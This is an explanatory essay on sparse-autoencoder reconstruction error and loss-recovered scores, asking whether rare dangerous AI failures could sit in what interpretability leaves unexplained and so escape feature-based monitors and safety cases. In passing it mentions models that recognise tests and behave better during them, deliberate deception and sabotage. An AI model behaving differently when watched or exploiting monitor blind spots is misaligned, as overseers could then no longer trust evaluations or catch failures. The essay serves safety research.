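# What interpretability leaves unexplained, and whether AI failures hide there

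## Decomposing a neural network, and what is left over

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains how neural networks behave by examining the computations inside them. Its practitioners want to learn more about a model than external tests can show. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a model may recognize a test and behave better during it, and that tests can show that a model has a capability but never prove that it lacks one.

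Interpretability's main methods rewrite a network's internal activity as a sum of parts that people can name. This sum always leaves some of the activity unexplained. That remainder matters for safety because an AI system's failures might lie there more often than its ordinary behavior does.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the old ones. The numbers that an input produces at a given place in the network are called the activations at that place. Activations change with the input, but the network's weights are fixed after training.

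In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two components. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" a few words earlier. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each component adds its output to the vector it receives. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the token's starting vector plus all the attention and MLP outputs up to that point.

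Later layers receive only this total, so a part of the vector affects the computation in the same way whether or not researchers have named it.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to read an activation is one coordinate, or neuron, at a time. This sometimes works in image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond only to curves. Such neurons are rare in language models, and most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity.

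The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks. It assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, which need not line up with any neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions if its features overlap slightly. These overlaps cause interference, in which an active feature adds a faint false signal to readings along neighboring directions. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom appear together.

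Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. Each feature was assigned an importance, which is its weight in the training loss, the score that training minimizes. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The features that a network drops or crowds together are thus the ones that contribute least to its average performance, and a safety reviewer might rank the features' importance differently.

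Recovering crowded features takes a nonlinear step that filters out weak signals. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two features share a single dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a threshold recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each.

Many features of language are very sparse. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence, whom language models know about even though their names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, therefore treats rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. At least in the toy models, safety-critical features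 get cleaner directions only to the extent that they also matter to the training loss.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features. Whether or not superposition is the cause, it makes sense to look for directions without expecting them to coincide with neurons.

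### Features plus an error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that searches for such directions. It takes an activation x from one place in the model. Its encoder computes a long list of coefficients a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, usually several times as many as x has coordinates, of which nearly all are zero on any one input. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a fixed direction, d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and adds up the results. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Whatever the sum misses is the error, e:

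x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + e

This equation holds exactly on every input because e is defined as the vector that makes it hold. But it can be uninformative if e is large or the directions are meaningless.

Researchers train the SAE on many activations to minimize the squared length of e plus a constant λ times the sum of the sizes of the coefficients. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the description easier to read but generally makes e longer. Keeping the description short therefore leaves some error, even after flawless training.

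Afterwards, researchers or other language models look at the texts on which each feature is most active and give it a label. The labels deserve some suspicion. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score does not show that the network uses the features in the dictionary.

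A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, x = (5, 4, 1), and the dictionary has two features:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0), with the label "cooking"
- d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with the label "request for instructions"

The encoder has to correct for the overlap between the directions, because measuring x along d₁ alone gives 5, which is too large for a₁. Only d₂ contributes to the second coordinate, so a₂ = 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5. The d₂ term also supplies 3 of the 5 units in the first coordinate, so a₁ = 2. The reconstruction is 2d₁ + 5d₂ = (5, 4, 0), and the leftover vector is e = (0, 0, 1).

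The leftover is 1 part in 42 of the activation's squared length, or about 2.4 percent, so the summary "a request for cooking instructions" looks nearly complete. But suppose a neuron in a later layer depends only on the third coordinate, which is 1 in the true activation and 0 in the reconstruction. If that neuron makes the model add a dangerous step to the recipe, the two named features describe almost the whole vector but omit what a safety reviewer needs to know. If no later layer uses the third coordinate, a leftover of the same size is harmless.

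A transcoder also uses a sum of sparse features plus an error, but it predicts an MLP's output vector from its input vector. Because it approximates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes what is present at one place in the network, researchers can use it to follow how features in one layer give rise to features in the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

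The remainder takes three main forms in this work. The first is the reconstruction error, which is the vector e itself. The second is the unrecovered loss, which is the predictive performance a model loses when researchers replace its activations with the reconstructions. The third appears in attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other and the output for a single prompt. It consists of the influences that the graph does not trace, including those from error nodes, which carry e and have no explanation of their own.

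### Failure models and safety cases

Engineers in older industries have long used failure models, which describe the mechanisms by which a system fails, to predict when and how often it will fail. The approach called physics of failure developed in microelectronics in the 1960s, according to IEEE's *Physics Of Failure*, after engineers found that a constant failure rate, an assumption they had borrowed from actuaries, poorly described how semiconductors wear out.

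Each time a car's engine warms up and cools down, the solder joints in its electronics expand and contract, and fatigue cracks in them grow a little. Under a standard formula, the Coffin–Manson relation, the number of cycles a joint survives falls as a power law as the strain in each cycle increases. An engineer who knows the temperature swings and the number of cold starts in a year can estimate when the joint will break. The model contains a mechanism (fatigue), the conditions that drive it (thermal cycling) and a rate.

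All of this depends on having the right list of mechanisms. In *Physics-of-failure (PoF) methodology for electronic reliability*, Hendricks, George and colleagues center the method on identifying failure modes, locations and mechanisms and recording the expected stresses. The equations for solder fatigue don't cover corrosion, so an engineer who leaves corrosion off the list will overestimate the life of the product, and nothing in the fatigue calculation will reveal the mistake.

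Failure models of this kind feed into safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a procedure for advanced AI in which the developer writes the case before a major decision such as deployment, an independent party reviews it, and the board or a regulator uses it to decide.

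Classical safety cases depend on understanding a system's parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists their assumptions: engineers build to a precise specification, know how each component behaves, and have analyzed all the hazards. Large AI models meet none of these conditions. Developers train them on a simple objective, such as predicting the next token, and discover afterwards what the models can do.

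As a result, many AI safety cases amount to a report that the developer looked for dangerous behavior and found none. Feakins and colleagues object that no other safety-critical industry would accept this. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights without crashes are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues propose managing risks from the start of development, with no special role for interpretability. Still, their objection shows that these safety cases lack a reason to expect safety beyond a clean test record.

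### How a dictionary might supply a failure model

A dictionary of features could in principle provide the list of parts. The features and the circuits that connect them would play the role of mechanisms such as fatigue. The inputs that activate them would be the conditions, and how often they activate in real use would give a rate.

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that listing every feature in a model would bring researchers much closer to showing that it has no circuits for deliberate deception. A complete list would also help with dangers that nobody had thought of. In *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah divides the possible safety failures of neural networks into known and unknown problems, and hopes that auditors who can read a network will catch the unknown ones.

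Roger Grosse of Anthropic later sketched a safety case along these lines. According to *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, the developer would identify "features of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and withdraw the model if they became active more than a handful of times in deployment. The sketch is one of three in a post that *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* summarizes, and Grosse cautions in the post that none of them fully addresses the risk of sabotage by the model.

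Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find these features. Dictionary learning generally picks up only features that occur somewhere in its data, and a feature of high concern must almost never occur in ordinary use. Researchers could collect activations from transcripts of harmful behavior, or push a model into misbehaving, but they would have to trust that the features they found also appear when a deployed model misbehaves unprompted. A reply defending the sketch accepted that this was an open problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise lists "enumerative safety", the reliable identification of all relevant mechanisms, among the field's unanswered questions.

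*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises a deeper objection. Checking every feature for danger makes sense only if features account for everything a network represents, and the essay argues that they probably don't. If so, the remainder includes things other than undiscovered features, and a larger dictionary would reduce it but never eliminate it.

### The question

A failure model built from a dictionary covers only failures that involve the named features. The share of failures that depend on the remainder matters more than the remainder's size. Suppose 5 percent of a model's ordinary performance depends on the remainder. If 5 percent of its failures do too, the failure model misses one in twenty, which a safety margin can allow for. But if half of the dangerous failures depend on the remainder, the failure model misses half of them. Measuring average performance would not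 distinguish these two cases.

The question is whether the remainder accounts for a larger share of rare and dangerous failures than of the model's ordinary behavior. In the imagined case, its share of those failures is ten times as large.

A failure can be "in the remainder" in two senses. In the causal sense, the failure depends on e, so it disappears or changes when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. In the diagnostic sense, no named feature, alone or in combination, distinguishes runs in which the model fails from runs in which it behaves well. A failure can meet one condition without the other. For example, if its cause lies in e but a named feature reliably becomes active alongside it, a monitor can catch the failure even though nobody can explain it. If a failure meets both conditions, a monitor that reads only the named features cannot detect it.

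## Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders

The reconstruction error is the most direct form of the remainder, because researchers can compute the vector e for any input. The size of e alone does not show what it contains or how much it affects the model's output, and both matter for whether failures could hide there.

### Sparsity and unexplained variance

Write x̂ for the reconstruction a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, so that e = x − x̂. In symbols, a basic SAE minimizes the average of

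‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

The second term, an L1 penalty, also shrinks the coefficients that remain active, so the reconstructed vector is too short. Newer designs control the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients, sets the rest to zero and minimizes only the first term. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalizes the number of features that exceed their thresholds.

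Two numbers describe the result. The first is the sparsity, L0, where E stands for the average over activations:

L0 = E[number of nonzero coefficients]

The second is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where x̄ is the average activation:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation. Some researchers report the same ratio as normalized mean squared error, and others report 1 − FVU as explained variance. An FVU is hard to interpret without the SAE's L0, because an SAE can usually reduce its error by using more features per activation.

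An FVU can mislead even when it is reported with its L0. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens, so that a single direction accounts for up to 99.9 percent of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an almost perfect FVU, however badly it reconstructs everything else. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, the overall FVU is about (1 − w) times the FVU of everything else. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The distortion is much smaller in other models. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the dominant direction holds 70 percent of the variance at the layer that Delisle and Tan measured,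 so the overall FVU would understate the FVU of everything else by a factor of a little over three.

### An error that stops shrinking

A larger dictionary should leave a smaller error, and for a while it does. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the trend at OpenAI. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small and on GPT-4, the company's flagship model of 2023. The largest had 16 million features. The error fell as a power law in the number of features n, but the curve fitted the measurements substantially better when they added a constant c:

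FVU ≈ αnᵝ + c, with β negative

As n grows, the first term approaches zero and the error levels off at c, which Gao and colleagues call the irreducible loss. In their formula for GPT-4, c falls from about 0.20 when 32 features may be active at once to about 0.16 when 512 may be. For a dictionary of 100,000 features with 32 active, the formula gives an FVU of about 0.43, so nearly half of the error would remain however many features were added to the dictionary.

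The constant is extrapolated from a fitted curve, and no theorem establishes a minimum error. Gao and colleagues had expected the constant to be zero, because a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct anything. With unlimited features, it could assign one to every possible activation, which would make reconstruction perfect without explaining anything. The constant therefore applies to dictionaries of a size that someone might train.

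Their best guess is that it arises because activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and SAEs learn the less structured ones very slowly. They tested the extreme case by training SAEs on random noise with 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2 small. As features were added, the error fell with an exponent of −0.04, against about −0.26 for real GPT-2 activations. At those rates, ten times as many features would remove about 45 percent of the error on real activations but only 9 percent on noise. A decline that slow looks much like a constant on a graph covering a few orders of magnitude.

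Activations contain useful signals that are not sparse, so reconstruction error may be more than noise. This matters because a model is unlikely to keep its dangerous behavior in noise. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined features that were active on more than a tenth of all tokens in Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the directions spanned by these features from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparse features had no such effect, so the density comes from the model rather than from SAE training. Some of the dense features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others help regulate how confident the model's predictions are.

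The dictionary has entries for these signals, so they are not part of the reconstruction error. But they show that a model can compute with signals that a sparse code describes badly. If the irreducible part of the error contains other signals like these, it contains information that the model uses in its computation.

### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the error vector directly in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using publicly released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each and discarded each passage's first 200 positions, which SAEs reconstruct unusually well. This left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 to fit their predictions and the other 97,000 to test them.

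They first tested whether a weighted sum of the coordinates of x could predict the squared length of e. It could, with an R² (the share of the variation a prediction accounts for) between 70 and 95 percent. The prediction was weakest in the first and last few layers. In most layers it did much better than predictions from the token's identity, the number of active features or the model's loss on that token.

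A weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation x should predict the squared length of the error e if the error consists largely of features that the dictionary has not learned. Suppose that each missing feature is at right angles to every other feature, and is either off or on with a fixed strength. When a missing feature of strength 3 is on, it adds 3² = 9 to the squared length of e. Measuring x along that feature's direction gives 3, and multiplying by a weight of 3 gives the same 9. Adding up these terms for all the missing features gives the squared length exactly. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction becomes approximate.

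Next, Engels and colleagues predicted the error vector e itself from the activation x, using a matrix B chosen to bring Bx as close as possible to e. The R² ranged from 15 to 72 percent across SAEs and fell as dictionaries grew. They also checked whether B merely corrected reconstructions that came out too short. If it did, Bx and x would have a cosine similarity close to 1, but the measured value was around 0.5. The result suggests that SAEs miss whole regions of activation space. It does not make those regions easier to understand, because Bx is a vector of numbers without labels.

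The prediction splits the error into two parts:

- The linear error is Bx, the part that the matrix predicts.
- The nonlinear error is e − Bx, the rest.

In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, while the linear error shrank. This is consistent with the falling R². Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.30, half of it linear and half nonlinear, so B predicts 50 percent of the error. If a larger dictionary lowers the linear part to 0.10 and leaves the nonlinear part at 0.15, the FVU falls to 0.25 and B predicts only 40 percent of the error.

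Engels and colleagues then extrapolated both trends to dictionaries larger than those they tested. The nonlinear error stayed constant and the total error leveled off slightly above it, so some linear error would remain at any dictionary size. This divides the error into three parts: error from absent features, which a larger dictionary would learn; linear error that would remain; and nonlinear error. The division depends on the nonlinear error staying constant beyond the sizes they tested. In other layers, it declined somewhat as dictionaries grew.

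One hypothesis about the error that persists is that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component that no short list of features can capture. The error would then have three sources: features missing from the dictionary, the dense component, and mistakes the SAE introduces through slightly wrong directions and coefficients. The linear error may come mostly from the missing features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error mostly from the SAE's mistakes.

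The difference affects what a failure model would miss. In the earlier example, x = (5, 4, 1) and the correct coefficient for "cooking" was 2. If the encoder had returned 1.5, the error would have been (0.5, 0, 1) instead of (0, 0, 1). The extra 0.5 lies exactly along the "cooking" direction, so it is a misreading of a feature the dictionary already has, and a more accurate coefficient would remove it. The 1 in the third coordinate is something the dictionary has no feature for, so removing it would require a new entry.

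Engels and colleagues tested the hypothesis by treating SAE reconstructions as if they were real activations, which gave them data with known features. They hid some features from the SAE and added noise either to its input, to imitate a dense component, or to its output, to imitate introduced mistakes. Their estimate of the dense component correlated with the input noise at 0.98, and their estimate of the introduced error correlated with the output noise at 0.90. But the method did not work on sums of random vectors, so it depends on real activations resembling what an SAE has learned.

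A further experiment trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE and another on the nonlinear part. The two parts were about equally large. If the nonlinear error contained fewer unlearned features, the SAE trained on it should perform worse. Both SAEs left more than half of the variance in their training data unexplained, about 59% for the nonlinear error and 54% for the linear error. Features from the nonlinear error also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of how well short descriptions predict when a feature is active. Both differences are in the expected direction, but small.

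### The same tokens and the same damage

Averages over 97,000 activations could hide large differences between tokens, so Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes token by token. They predicted the squared length of a larger SAE's error by multiplying that of a smaller SAE's error by a single constant. The predictions were accurate, though less so for SAEs that differed more in size. Larger SAEs mostly have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. On these tokens, too, the linear part of the error shrank as SAEs grew, and the nonlinear part barely changed.

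Reconstruction error is therefore spread unevenly over text, and a larger dictionary does little to even it out. This unevenness is necessary for AI failures to concentrate in the error, but the experiment used ordinary text and did not test whether the tokens with high error had anything to do with failures.

Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced x with the reconstruction plus one part of the error and measured how much of the lost predictive performance came back. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear error. On average, then, the nonlinear part is not especially important to the predictions.

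Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. The first kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches for better coefficients for each activation. This reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, which suggests that poorly chosen coefficients are not its main source. Wrong feature directions could still be the main source, because gradient pursuit doesn't change them.

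The second attempt predicted the error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier components of the model. These outputs accounted for 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. The SAE's own reconstruction accounted for half of the nonlinear error, but Engels and colleagues warn against giving this result much weight, since they computed the nonlinear error from that same reconstruction.

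### Is the error harmless noise?

A large reconstruction error can have little effect on the model's output if it lies along directions that later layers ignore. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 on GPT-2 small. Gurnee replaced x with its reconstruction x̂ and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For comparison, Gurnee also replaced x with a random point as far from x as x̂ was.

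Over 2 million tokens, the reconstruction disturbed the output about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, so it did not come from errors accumulating over a passage. The reconstructions were also too short, but that did not explain the gap. Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and may be missing important parts of what the model represents. At a single token position, many reconstructions disturbed the output about as much as the random points, while others disturbed it far more.

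The comparison depends on what counts as random. Gurnee's random points spread the disturbance evenly over all directions, but activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a model is unlikely to respond much to directions that its activations seldom use. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates at each position. If later layers responded strongly to only 50 directions, an evenly spread disturbance would put on average 50/768, or about 6.5 percent, of its squared length into those directions. An error made of missing or misread features could put nearly all of its squared length there. It would then do far more damage than the random point, even if it did no more damage than any other disturbance made of features.

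In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found evidence that the effect of changing an activation depends on the direction of the change. They moved an activation either toward another real activation or toward an artificial one, drawn at random with the same average and pattern of variation as real activations. Moving it toward the real activation changed the output sooner. They did not test SAE errors.

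Their comparison also had a flaw, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024) identified in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. A push from x toward another activation y follows the direction y − x, so it subtracts some of the original activation as well as adding some of y, and erasing the original has a large effect of its own. Heimersheim has since added a note to the first report expressing less confidence in its result about sensitive directions.

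Lee and Heimersheim fixed this flaw by pushing x along u − v, the difference between two unrelated activations. This direction varies the way activations do but has nothing to do with x. They reran Gurnee's test with each push as long as the SAE error. They found the same gap as Gurnee when they compared SAE errors with evenly spread noise, but most of it closed when they used the new baseline instead. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the baseline disturbed the output about equally, though the match varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues cite this work as showing that the effect disappears, but the results for individual layers don't support a claim that strong.

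The SAE's error does not resemble evenly spread noise, but for the most part it does no more damage than the difference u − v, which is an ordinary change in what an activation represents. Such a change is still harmful. If activations are sums of features, then u − v is a mixture of the features that distinguish two unrelated pieces of text. An SAE error that does as much damage as a piece of this mixture has changed something the model uses.

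These results weaken the claim that SAEs miss precisely what matters most in a model, but they do not justify ignoring the error. They come from one small model and are mostly averages over ordinary web text, so they cannot show whether the error matters more when a model fails.

The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect in other settings too. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct the activation of a passage's first token better than any other, relative to its size, but that replacing it with the reconstruction damages the model's predictions more. Later tokens rely on this activation being unusually large. Conversely, *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that learn only the part of an activation that a linear prediction misses. When activations at several layers were replaced at once, these SAEs explained less variance than standard ones but preserved more of the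 model's predictive performance.

### A small error with the wrong features

A small reconstruction error does not prove that the dictionary is right. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers test whether a dictionary with low error is correct on artificial activations that they build from known features.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, built 64-dimensional activations from 256 features, with about eight or fewer active at a time, to learn when SAEs recover the true features and when they merge pairs that occur together. In 200 training runs, the SAEs neither recovered the full set of features nor merged such pairs. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, and the fraction of variance unexplained works out to roughly 0.1 percent or less. Yet in every setting, an average of at most 3.6 percent of the features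 had their own learned direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

The median feature had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73 with its closest learned direction, depending on the setting. The closest of 256 random directions would reach about 0.35. Training for twice as long made almost no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it. A further 3,300 runs with the optimizer most researchers use also produced no full recovery, though a third of these had too few features to succeed.

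The SAEs achieved this low error without being sparse. They used about 12 to 28 times as many active features as the true description, or at least 75 for a vector with 64 coordinates. With that many active features, almost any set of directions can reconstruct the vector well. Plascencia tested only basic SAEs with an L1 penalty, whereas the SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied use around 60 active features for vectors with thousands of coordinates. The experiment shows that a tiny error is uninformative unless L0, the number of active features, is also small.

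A small L0 does not show that an SAE has found the true features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and a target of 20 active features, which matched the true average. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of the three found only 3 of the 3,200, even at a looser matching threshold of 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent of the features, so recovery depended on the choice of design.

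When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. On real language models, the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues held close to their random starting directions still explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for fully trained ones.

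When the true features are unknown, researchers can still train the same SAE twice from different random starting points and compare the results. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction stops improving within tens of passes through the data, at which point the directions from different runs are still no more similar than random ones. In a small model trained on arithmetic, the error leveled off after 20 passes, but agreement between runs kept rising for more than a thousand.

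Delisle and Tan found the most disagreement among the features that matter most to a failure model. They ranked features by how much the language model's loss increased when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. They traced this to the dominant direction that distorts the FVU, which each run represents with different features. Handling that direction separately raised agreement on the top 50 to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models. Without that correction, two teams could train equally accurate dictionaries on the same model and identify almost entirely different features as the most important.

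## Loss recovered and what an average hides

The second form of the remainder is the predictive performance a model loses when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the true activation x. Researchers usually report it with a score called loss recovered, which is averaged over all the test text.

### Three losses and a percentage

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss at one position, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.14 gives a loss of about 2 nats, and each additional nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

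Loss recovered is calculated from three average losses. L_model is the loss of the unmodified model, L_reconstructed is the loss when x̂ replaces x, and L_ablated is the loss when an uninformative vector, usually all zeros, replaces x.

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_model)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent on loss recovered. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that an SAE that always outputs the zero vector scores 0 percent. Suppose the model's loss is 12.0 nats with the zero vector, 2.1 with the SAE's reconstruction and 2.0 when unmodified. The score is (12.0 − 2.1) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 9.9 / 10, or 99 percent.

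This score is high largely because the ablated model's loss is so high, at 12.0 nats. Setting the residual stream to zero partway through a model erases everything the earlier layers computed. A program that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so the ablated model does worse than blind guessing. If the baseline were instead a crude language model with a loss of 3.0 nats, the same SAE would score 0.9 / 1.0, or 90 percent.

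The percentage is therefore hard to interpret on its own. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* complains that readers cannot tell how good a reconstruction is without the original model's loss and the baseline, which papers do not always report. A commenter there gives plausible losses of 13 nats for the ablated model, 3 with the SAE and 2 without it. The score is then about 91 percent, even though the SAE raises the model's loss by a full nat.

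Scores from different places in a model are not comparable either. Zeroing the output of one MLP might raise the loss by only 0.1 nats, because the residual stream still carries everything else. An SAE on that MLP that raises the loss by 0.02 nats would score 80 percent, while the residual-stream SAE in the first example raises it five times as much and scores 99 percent. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, avoids the problem by using the raw increase in loss as its main measure. Its residual-stream SAEs consistently raise the loss more than its SAEs for MLP or attention outputs. The paper conjectures that even small errors in the residual stream can hurt the model's predictions, while the model can tolerate fairly large errors in a single component's output.

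Zero ablation is still common. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both use it. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also reports a score based on KL divergence, but divides by the divergence that zero ablation causes, so the same baseline inflates the score. In *C²R* (2026), every SAE design tested except the Matryoshka SAE recovered the full loss. *SAEBench* calls a good trade-off between sparsity and this kind of accuracy necessary but not sufficient, since small gains in it often don't improve results on tests of interpretability.

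### Converting lost performance into compute

Gao and colleagues rejected the zero-ablation score because even a poor account of a model's behavior can do well on it. They proposed estimating how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. Loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as training compute grows, so researchers can read the equivalent compute off that curve.

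An SAE with 16 million features recovered 98.2 percent of the loss in GPT-4, measured against zero ablation. But with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10 percent of its pretraining compute.

A simplified curve shows how both figures can be true. Suppose loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. If the full model has a loss of 2.0 nats, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.24, about 12 percent higher. Against an ablated loss of 12.0 nats, 2.24 still scores 97.6 percent. On the same curve, the SAE that scored 99 percent in the first example leaves the model performing only as well as one trained with 38 percent of its compute. The last few hundredths of a nat take the most compute to remove, but they look negligible on a linear scale that runs up to 12.

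Bushnaq guessed that inserting most SAEs would reduce a model's performance to that of one trained with 1 to 10 percent of the original compute, or worse, and knew of no reported result better than the one for GPT-4. The estimate is rough because Bushnaq found the scores in most papers hard to convert. It also covers only one SAE at one layer, whereas tracing a circuit through several layers requires inserting several SAEs at once.

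The conversion requires a reliable curve for the model family, which outsiders often lack. One reply to Bushnaq also argues that SAEs can be useful tools even if they lose a great deal of effective compute. A more basic limitation for the question of rare failures is that the conversion starts from L_reconstructed, which is an average over text. It therefore corrects the scale of the score but adds no information about which predictions the SAE damaged.

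### One token in a million

Suppose an SAE reconstructs activations well except in one situation, which occurs at one token in a million. In that situation, replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raises the loss on the next token by 10 nats. This divides the token's probability by about 22,000, so a token that was 90 percent likely drops to about 0.004 percent.

The mean loss rises by 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats. If the ablated model's loss is 10 nats higher than the original's, loss recovered falls by 0.0001 percentage points. No one reports the score to that many digits, so two SAEs that differ only in this way would have the same reported score.

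A typical test might not include the token at all. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* computes the score on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 128,000 tokens. If the rare tokens are scattered at random, a sample of that size has about a 12 percent chance of containing at least one. If it does contain one, the score drops by about 0.0008 percentage points, which is still too small to notice.

The same arithmetic applies to dangerous behavior. If a model acts on a harmful intention once in a million tokens and the SAE omits whatever produces the action, loss recovered can stay at 99 percent or higher. Averaging causes the score to miss the omission, regardless of the quality of the baseline, and scores based on average compute or average variance explained have the same problem.

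### What a low mean guarantees

A low average does rule some things out, and a simple inequality gives the limit. Cross-entropy loss is a poor quantity to use for this, because it grades predictions against text that someone else wrote. An SAE can make the model's prediction better at one token and worse at another, and the two changes cancel in the mean. KL divergence compares the modified model directly with the original. If the original gives token t the probability p(t) and the modified model gives it q(t), then

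KL = Σ p(t) ln[p(t) / q(t)]

summed over all tokens t. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so nothing cancels.

Suppose that on a fraction f of inputs the divergence is at least t nats. Those inputs alone contribute at least f × t to the mean m, and no other input can contribute less than zero. Therefore f × t ≤ m, or

f ≤ m / t

If a model's mean divergence from the original is 0.1 nats, Markov's inequality implies that it can diverge by 10 nats or more on at most 0.1 / 10 = 1 percent of inputs. No tighter bound is possible without more information, because a model that matches the original exactly on 99 percent of inputs and diverges by 10 nats on the rest has a mean divergence of exactly 0.1 nats.

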